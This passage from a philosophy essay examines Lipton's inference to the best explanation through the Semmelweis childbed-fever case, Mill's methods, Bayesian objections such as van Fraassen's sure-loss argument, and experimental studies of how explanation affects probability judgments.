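### Mill's method of difference

John Stuart Mill's method of difference, published in 1843, gives the same conclusion without mentioning explanation. If two cases differ in only one circumstance and in the effect, that circumstance is causally involved. Steven Rappaport argued in 1996 that Lipton's account does not really differ from Mill's methods. Scholl (2014), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in the Catch-22*, agrees that the method of difference is enough for the Vienna case. Semmelweis's own words support them, since he wrote that the doctors'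 clinic had made no other change, however small, that could account for even part of the decline.

One of Lipton's two answers was what he called the problem of multiple differences. No two cases differ in just one respect. Between the spring and summer of 1847 the weather changed, new patients arrived, and many other things happened that nobody wrote down. Mill's rule does not tell us which of these differences matters. Lipton thought we pick the one that would best explain the effect. Cadaveric matter supplies a mechanism and a single explanation for the gap between the clinics, the fever's decline after disinfection, and its rarity among women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital.

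Rappaport proposed ruling out any circumstance that sometimes occurs without the effect. If someone starts singing just as the wind gets up, we know the singing does not move the leaves, because we have often heard people sing on still days. Scholl rejects this principle because most causes work only when other conditions are in place. Switching on a coffee machine is one of the causes of coffee, even though it produces none when the tank is empty.

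Scholl's own solution is that we need to know only how often the other causes act, not what they are. Imagine a badly wired house in which any light switch turns on every light. A woman wants to know whether the switch in her room works. She leaves it alone for a while and watches the light. If the light hardly ever comes on during that time, but comes on when she flips the switch, she can conclude that the switch works, even if she has no idea how many other switches there are.

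Semmelweis answered his critics in a similar way. Professor Levy of Copenhagen objected that seven good months might just be one of the disease's natural lulls. Semmelweis replied in 1861 that it was now a matter of twelve years, not seven months. Levy's objection was reasonable when he made it, because the rate had been low even without chlorine washing. Kadar and Croft give it as 1.02% for February 1847, three months before the washing began.

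This seems to deal with differences that come and go by chance, but not with those that the washing itself produced. Chlorine removed cadaveric matter from the doctors' hands, killed bacteria, and may have left traces that reached the patients. Watching the clinic for another twelve years would not show which of these mattered. Scholl concedes this, but replies that Lipton's approach would lead to the false conclusion that cadaveric matter itself caused the fever. Bacteria cause it, and sterilized cadaveric matter would have been harmless.

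That is a good reason not to trust the loveliest explanation, but Lipton claimed that people do infer it, and Semmelweis did conclude more than the washing had shown. Scholl argues that he relied on other experiments to support the rest of his conclusion. Semmelweis introduced pus and other fluids into the wombs of rabbits, and some of them developed changes like those of childbed fever. Scholl admits that the work was haphazard, with few animals, no known controls, and far larger doses than a hand would carry. Kadar and Croft disagree with Scholl about the purpose of this work. They think Semmelweis was responding to critics who said that a fall in deaths after the washing did not prove that the washing had caused it.

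Lipton's other answer was the problem of inferred differences. Mill's rule applies to differences we already know about, but Semmelweis could not see cadaveric matter on hands that looked clean. Lipton argued that Semmelweis had to infer its presence because it would explain the deaths. Rappaport replied that another of Mill's methods covers such cases. In that method, we subtract the effects of the known causes and attribute the remainder to something else, as astronomers did when they inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Scholl objected that the astronomers already knew how gravity works, whereas Semmelweis had yet to establish that cadaveric matter causes fever.

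Scholl points out instead that Semmelweis could smell the matter on the doctors' hands. He took the smell that lingered after washing with soap as proof that soap was not enough, and he wanted the chlorine to remove even the smell. So he had evidence of the matter that did not depend on what it would explain. But he could not smell it entering a patient's blood, which was how it was supposed to make her ill, so Lipton's answer still has some force for that step.

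### The only explanation left

Bird noticed that Lipton never says what makes the cadaveric hypothesis lovelier than its rivals. He thinks Lipton didn't need to, because Semmelweis had shown that the rivals were false. Bird calls this reasoning Holmesian inference, after Sherlock Holmes's advice to eliminate the impossible and accept whatever remains. If a fact has an explanation, only certain hypotheses could explain it, and the evidence has refuted all but one, it follows deductively that the remaining one is true. In Bird's view, the inference establishes only that something on the hands of the doctors and students, which washing removed, made the difference between the clinics, not that it was cadaveric matter.

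Alex Broadbent, whom Bird quotes, doubts that rerouting the priest refuted anything. The effects of religion might be delayed, or the priest's sudden absence might have alarmed the women as much as his presence had. He says such hypotheses are consistent with the evidence but "incredibly unlovely". It is not clear that they are unlovely, since a fright from the priest that took a year to wear off would explain the unchanged death rate quite well. The problem with this explanation is that it is unlikely, because we have no reason to believe it.

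Lipton had anticipated this kind of objection. Gijsbers quotes his concession that Semmelweis in effect switched from seeking the best explanation of the original data to seeking the only explanation of a richer set. But Lipton thought that new evidence rarely refutes a hypothesis outright, and that more often it is logically compatible with both rivals but only one can explain it.

Gijsbers replies that evidence can make a hypothesis improbable without contradicting it. If the priest had been the main cause of the extra deaths, sending him another way would very probably have reduced them. It did not, so he probably was not the cause, and we can conclude this without asking how lovely the hypothesis is. We also do not drop a hypothesis just because it fails to explain something new. Gijsbers returns to the two people who fall ill after eating wild mushrooms, and supposes that a stranger's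 fingerprints turn up on their wine bottle. Poisonous mushrooms do not explain the fingerprints, but somebody in the shop must have handled the bottle, so the fingerprints are no reason to stop blaming the mushrooms.

Gijsbers's account fits the priest and birth-position hypotheses better than Lipton's does. In both cases Semmelweis changed one thing and the death rate stayed high. But Gijsbers allows that explanation mattered earlier, because Semmelweis found his hypotheses and worked out how to test them by looking for something that would explain the difference between the clinics.

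Norton thinks the case does not support Lipton's account at all, because Mill's methods explain it just as well. More generally, he argues that such inferences do not owe their success to a general rule about explanation. Facts particular to each case justify the inference, and here the important fact was that nothing else relevant changed when the washing began. Norton finds something similar in a series of famous cases from other sciences. For instance, almost any theory of the universe could allow for some background radiation, but the big bang theory prevailed because astronomers spent years establishing the radiation's exact form and showing that the rival theories could not account for it.

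Norton uses "could not account for it" in a weaker sense than "could not explain it", usually to mean that the evidence does not follow from the theory. But if only entailment matters, the robin at noon again supports the hypothesis that all badgers feed at night. Norton would have to find facts about each case that rule out such results.

### How well did Semmelweis reason?

These philosophers disagree about how Semmelweis reasoned but agree that he reasoned well. Dana Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, denies that he did, and so is not puzzled that other doctors rejected his views for so long. Kadar and Croft report her suggestion that the doctors rejected them partly because he had already claimed twice to have found the only cause of the fever. Kadar and Croft reply that he never published those earlier versions, and that his contemporaries objected on other grounds.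 In 1849 Wieger published figures showing 45 deaths in the doctors' clinic in 1848, against at least 238 in every year before the disinfection. A Paris medical journal responded that something else could have caused the fall, since epidemics of childbed fever were known to come and go.

Bird's account gives Tulodziecki some support. Semmelweis insisted that decaying matter caused every case of the fever, and where he could find no outside source, he said the women had infected themselves. Yet only about 0.5% of women who gave birth at home died, compared with over 3% in the midwives' clinic, and self-infection should have been as common at home. He seems to have argued well about the doctors' hands but badly about the disease in general. This makes the case less useful as a model of how scientists ought to reason, but it is not a problem for Lipton's description, which has to cover bad reasoning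 as well as good.

### From one case to science in general

Lipton's pattern may not fit other experiments, even if it fits this one. Aizawa, in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, accepts that "Why was the death rate high in one clinic and not in the other?" suits Semmelweis's problem, but finds that such questions suit only some controlled experiments. In one that they don't suit, Hodgkin and Huxley explained the reversed current in their nerve fiber by concluding that the voltage change had made its membrane more permeable to sodium in both seawater and the sodium-free solution. Sodium then flowed into the fiber when there was plenty outside and out of it when there was none.

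If we ask only what differed between the two trials, we find the sodium in the solution and the direction in which it flowed, but we miss the change in the membrane, which was the same in both. Aizawa gives a similar example from psychology. A hungry rat went to the arm of a maze that held food, and a thirsty rat went to the arm that held water. Edward Tolman inferred that both rats had formed a map of the maze. Aizawa uses these examples against a rule modeled on Mill's method of difference, but they seem equally awkward for Lipton's Difference Condition.

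Lipton offered only a partial description of scientific inference, so he can admit exceptions that would refute a claim about all of it. The Vienna case is also poor evidence of what scientists usually do, because two clinics with such different death rates make an unusually clear example. Mill's method works best when someone can change one thing and watch what happens, which a geologist studying what ended an ice age cannot do. Scholl expects that there are harder cases, where the method does not apply and we may need something like inference to the best explanation.

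The evidence about Semmelweis's own thinking is also limited. Much of it comes from a book he published in 1861, fourteen years after the disinfection began, when he was still arguing with his critics. He naturally gave the reasons he thought would persuade them. The loveliness of his hypothesis could have influenced him without his mentioning or even noticing it. Testing whether loveliness has this effect would require questioning many people and varying how well a hypothesis explains the evidence while keeping its probability the same.

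## Explanation and probability: the calculation and the experiments

To tell whether loveliness affects what people believe, we need a standard for how far the evidence alone should change their minds. Philosophers usually take it from Bayes's theorem, a result of probability theory:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before we learn E. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of E if H is true. We multiply the two and divide by the overall probability of E to get the posterior, P(H | E), which is the probability of H after we learn E. Lipton's "likeliness" corresponds to the posterior, not to the likelihood. Bayesians hold that when we learn E, our confidence in H should equal the posterior.

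Suppose Ann is sure that either a squirrel or a pigeon is emptying her bird feeder, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Squirrels shell seeds and pigeons mostly swallow them whole, so she puts the probability of finding husks on the ground at 0.8 if it is a squirrel and 0.2 if it is a pigeon. The overall probability of husks is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If she finds husks, the posterior probability that it is a squirrel is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

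Someone might think Ann should be more than 0.8 confident in the squirrel, because it explains the husks so well. She could add a bonus of 0.5 to the squirrel's 0.4 before dividing. The squirrel would have 0.9 and the pigeon 0.1, which add up to 1, so dividing by the total would leave her confidence in the squirrel at 0.9.

### Betting against the bonus

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen argued that such a bonus is irrational because it exposes people to a sure loss. He took the argument from David Lewis. Before Ann looks under the feeder, she sells a bookmaker a bet for $0.80. If there are husks, she will owe him $1 if the thief is a squirrel and nothing if it is a pigeon. If there are no husks, she will refund his money. She considers this price fair because she gives a squirrel a probability of 0.8 if there are husks. She also pays $0.05 for a side bet that returns $0.10 if there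 are husks, which is fair if the probability of husks is 0.5. If she then finds husks, the bonus raises her probability for a squirrel to 0.9, so she considers $0.90 a fair price for the first bet and buys it back.

| | Husks | No husks |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the first bet | +$0.80 | $0 (refunded) |
| Buys it back | −$0.90 | – |
| Pays for the side bet | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Collects on the side bet | +$0.10 | $0 |
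| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

Ann loses five cents whatever she finds, and she could have worked this out in advance. Without the bonus, she would have bought the first bet back for $0.80, gaining five cents if there were husks and losing five if there were none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), van Fraassen concluded that a rule for rewarding explanation is redundant if it agrees with Bayes's rule and incoherent if it doesn't.

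Igor Douven defends the bonus. He found that in a model of coin tossing, a rule with a bonus usually assigned a high probability to the true hypothesis about the coin's bias sooner than Bayes's rule did. In *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, Douven and Schupbach (2015) argue that this speed may be worth the risk of losing money to a bookmaker. They also argue that bets concern how we should act rather than what we should believe.

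### Lipton's reconciliation

Lipton rejected the bonus, according to *A Critical Discussion Of The Compatibility Of Bayesianism And Inference To The Best Explanation*. He thought explanation helps people arrive at the numbers that go into the theorem. Ann has no table of husk frequencies, so she gets her 0.8 by picturing how a squirrel eats, which also shows her that a squirrel would explain the husks. Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, quotes Lipton's suggestion that we use "judgements of loveliness as a barometer of likelihood". Lipton thought priors also come partly from explanatory considerations.

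Explanation also helps with two tasks that the theorem doesn't cover. Ann has to think of squirrels and pigeons, which she does by asking what would explain an empty feeder. She also has to decide what evidence to look for. She looks for husks on the ground rather than checking the date on the seed packet because a squirrel would explain husks. People who find the calculation too hard can also judge the explanations instead, and they often get the same answer.

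On this account, Ann's confidence moves to 0.8 and the bookmaker cannot exploit her. The account also applies when no explanation is good enough to accept. Lange reports Timothy McGrew's complaint that, under Lipton's "good enough" formula, the explanatory virtues were worthless until there was enough evidence for a definite conclusion. If explanation affects probabilities, it can make a doctor slightly more confident in a diagnosis she is not yet ready to give.

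The reviewers of Lipton's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought he had conceded too much. They asked what happens when explanatory judgment and Bayes's theorem disagree. Lipton repeatedly answers that the theorem is right and that explanation shows why people went wrong, which makes inference to the best explanation a fallible aid to Bayesian reasoning. This is a serious objection if Lipton meant to tell us how we ought to reason. But he was mainly describing how people do reason, and the reviewers grant that few people calculate probabilities in daily life. They also complained that he should have worried more about justification.

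It is also hard to tell from someone's probabilities whether explanation influenced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a neighbor who thinks explanation irrelevant might give the best explanation an even higher prior than a follower of Lipton would. A lovelier explanation also doesn't always have a higher posterior. Samir Okasha, who also wanted to reconcile the two approaches, proposed that a better explanation has a higher prior, or gives the evidence a higher likelihood, or both. Gijsbers's long story about the cheap roses meets this condition because it gives the roses a higher likelihood, but it is still less probable than the short story.

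### Lange's objection and his alternative

Lange objects that Lipton's reconciliation leaves out explanatory quality itself. Suppose two students hand in exams with the same ten mistakes. The hypothesis that they worked independently has a high prior, say 0.9, but gives the matching mistakes a likelihood of, say, 1 in 10,000. A second hypothesis adds that both happened to make exactly these mistakes. It gives the evidence a likelihood of 1, but its prior is tiny. Both hypotheses are unlovely because they treat the match as a coincidence. Yet on Lipton's approach, this fault has to count against the likelihood in the first case and against the prior in the second. Lange's own example is the contest between the Copernican and Ptolemaic models of the heavens, in which explanatory considerations favored Copernicus.

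A Bayesian could reply that this makes no difference to the result. The first hypothesis has a prior of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.0001, and the second has a prior of 0.00009 and a likelihood of 1, so the products, and therefore the posteriors, are equal. Lange could accept this result, because his complaint is that the calculation hides what the two hypotheses have in common, which inference to the best explanation was supposed to show.

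His alternative also follows Bayes's theorem and has no bonus. On his account, a hypothesis gains credibility if it would give a fact the same kind of explanation we have found for similar facts. Suppose a landlord has traced the damp in three apartments to one leaking gutter. When a fourth apartment becomes damp, he has reason to favor the hypothesis that the gutter is the cause again. If each earlier damp patch had turned out to have its own cause, this unifying hypothesis would be less credible. The account therefore has no fixed list of explanatory virtues, and it does not require showing that unified or simple theories have mostly been true throughout the history of science.

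Other evidence can also outweigh explanatory quality. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and on average about 400 times as far away, so they look almost the same size. Lange grants that a common cause would explain this better than coincidence would, but we have better evidence that it is a coincidence.

Lange's account is more convincing than a general preference for lovely theories, though it comes close to Fumerton's view that we trust such preferences only because of their track record. Unlike Fumerton's, Lange's track record consists of explanations, so the landlord needs to know what caused the earlier damp, not just that there was some. But we cannot use the account to say how he should have chosen an explanation for the first damp apartment, before he had found any others to compare it with.

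### Mistakes about probability

Lipton's description of how people reason needs psychological evidence, and he found some in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on errors in judging probability. One such error is to ignore how common something is to begin with. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. If someone picked at random tests positive, how probable is it that they have the disease?

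The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 2%, though many people are tempted to say 95%. If 100,000 people take the test, the 100 who have the disease will test positive, and so will 4,995 of the 99,900 who do not. Only 100 of the 5,095 positive results are correct. In Bayes's theorem, the calculation is 1 × 0.001 divided by 0.05095.

Lipton thought people make this mistake because the disease would explain the positive result so well that they overlook how rare the disease is. He gave a similar account of people's judgments about Linda, a character Kahneman and Tversky invented, who was politically active as a student. People often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Lipton's explanation was that the longer description makes better sense of her past.

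These errors show that people often depart from Bayes's theorem, but they are weaker evidence that loveliness is the reason. If we treat the disease and good health as equally probable before the test, the theorem itself gives the disease a probability of 1 divided by 1.05, or about 95%. Someone who forgot the prior would therefore get the same wrong answer without thinking about explanations. The philosopher Colin Howson used such cases to argue that inference to the best explanation commits the same fallacy. His objection has some force against inference to the best explanation as an account of how people ought to reason, but a description of how they do reason should include their mistakes.

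### Balls from an urn

A better test asks people about explanation and probability separately. Jonah Schupbach published an experiment of this kind in 2011, in which 26 people took part in individual interviews. Each saw two urns, urn A with 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B with 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a coin to choose an urn, did not reveal which it was, and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, participants rated how well the hypothesis that the balls came from urn A explained the draws so far, on a scale from "extremely poor" to "extremely good", and did the same for urn B. They also estimated the probability that the chosen urn was A. If the first ball was black, the correct answer was two-thirds, because a black ball is twice as probable from urn A as from urn B.

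Douven and Schupbach used these data to compare ways of predicting the participants' estimates. Their Bayesian model used only the correct probabilities and accounted for 83% of the variation in the estimates. Their explanationist model added the two explanation ratings and accounted for 90%. Since extra information nearly always improves the fit, they also compared the models on AIC, which penalizes added predictors. The Bayesian model scored over 120 points worse, and by a common rule of thumb, a model that scores more than 10 points worse than its rival has basically no support.

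So people's ratings of the explanations helped predict their beliefs beyond what the correct probabilities could predict. But this doesn't show whether the ratings or the beliefs came first. A participant who overestimated the probability of urn A would probably also have rated it a good explanation, so her rating would have predicted her estimate even if she had based the rating on the estimate. Wesley Salmon had said that we call an explanation best because we already think it most likely, and the urn data are compatible with that. The two hypotheses also hardly differ in loveliness as Lipton understood it. Neither has more scope or a more detailed mechanism, and they differ mainly in how probable they make the draws.

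Douven and Schupbach also replaced the ratings with scores for explanatory power calculated from the probabilities alone. These models also did better than the Bayesian one, though not as well as the model with the real ratings. Since the scores contain only probabilities, they may have helped merely because people's estimates do not rise in a straight line with the correct answers.

The same two researchers reported three experiments in *The role of explanatory considerations in updating* (2015) and concluded that the results strongly support the explanationist model. Costello and Watts had attributed several well-known biases to sampling error, which would make those biases compatible with broadly Bayesian reasoning. Douven questions whether their account can be extended to the effects of explanation in *Can the Evidence for Explanatory Reasoning Be Explained Away?* (2020).

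Three studies in *Explanatory considerations guide pursuit* (2019) come closer to separating explanation from probability. They concerned both which hypotheses people believe and which they choose to investigate further. Ratings of explanatory quality predicted both, and predicted belief more strongly. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for how probable the participants thought the hypotheses were, so the ratings were probably not just another way of stating a probability. But people report their probabilities imprecisely, so the adjustment may not have removed all of probability's influence.

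Experiments that change the explanation itself avoid some of this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Tania Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne explained a property either by its mechanism or by its function. For example, one could explain a flower's scent by its chemistry or by the bees it attracts. The kind of explanation affected how readily people generalized the property to other things. This is good evidence that explanations influence inference, though one kind need not be lovelier than the other.

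Lombrozo also found in 2007 that people sometimes greatly overrate the probability of simpler explanations. Of these results, this one comes closest to what Lipton needs, which is a case where people favor a hypothesis for its loveliness more than the evidence supports. Gijsbers could accept the finding and still disagree with Lipton, because he denies that simplicity makes an explanation lovelier. The influence of explanation is also not always harmful. When Douven returned to the experiments he had run with Schupbach, he found that participants who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate.

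### What scientists write and say

Most of this research is not about working scientists, whose reasoning Lipton especially wanted to describe. Mizrahi, in *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, looked for signs of the virtues in scientists' publications. In December 2019 he searched the JSTOR archive in nine subjects, from physics to sociology, for words such as "simple", "accurate" and "consistent" within ten words of "theory", "hypothesis" or "model". He divided the number of publications with such a pairing by the number that used "theory", "hypothesis" or "model". The table gives the most frequent virtue in each of four subjects.

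| Subject | Near "theory" | Near "hypothesis" | Near "model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Simplicity, 19% | Simplicity, 7% | Simplicity, 26% |
| Chemistry | Simplicity, 10% | Consistency, 3% | Simplicity, 21% |
| Astronomy | Simplicity, 6% | Consistency, 6% | Accuracy, 23% |
| Biological sciences | Simplicity, 3% | Consistency, 9% | Simplicity and accuracy, 12% each |

Mizrahi concludes that scientists do appeal to the virtues, but rather infrequently. He thinks it would be surprising if the virtues were important and scientists did not mention them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks scientists openly argue from loveliness, but it is less of a problem for Lipton, who thought that explanatory judgments can work without our noticing them. The search also covered only part of Lipton's list, including simplicity and scope but not mechanism or unification, and a theory can be accurate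 and consistent without giving much understanding.

Mizrahi's search counts how often scientists discuss a virtue, not how often it persuades them, so high percentages would not have proved Lipton right either. One passage Mizrahi gives as an example of a successful search comes from an astronomy paper that mentions "the simplest hypothesis" in order to reject it.

Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers, and found that all three groups ranked the virtues in a very similar order. All three also cared more about having few basic principles than about having few kinds of entities. But a scientist may value simplicity because simple theories are easier to use, and van Fraassen insists that some reasons for accepting a theory, like this one, are not reasons for believing it. The rankings alone therefore do not show that scientists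 treat loveliness as a sign of truth.

Schindler's other results are more relevant. Social scientists in particular regarded simplicity as an epistemic virtue, one that bears on whether a theory is true, while philosophers did not. In the 2021 preprint of the paper, he reports that all three groups regarded unification as an epistemic virtue too. Lipton would have expected this answer from scientists. But the survey records their opinions about theories in general, and a scientist can believe that unified theories are more likely to be true without having chosen any of her own theories for that reason.
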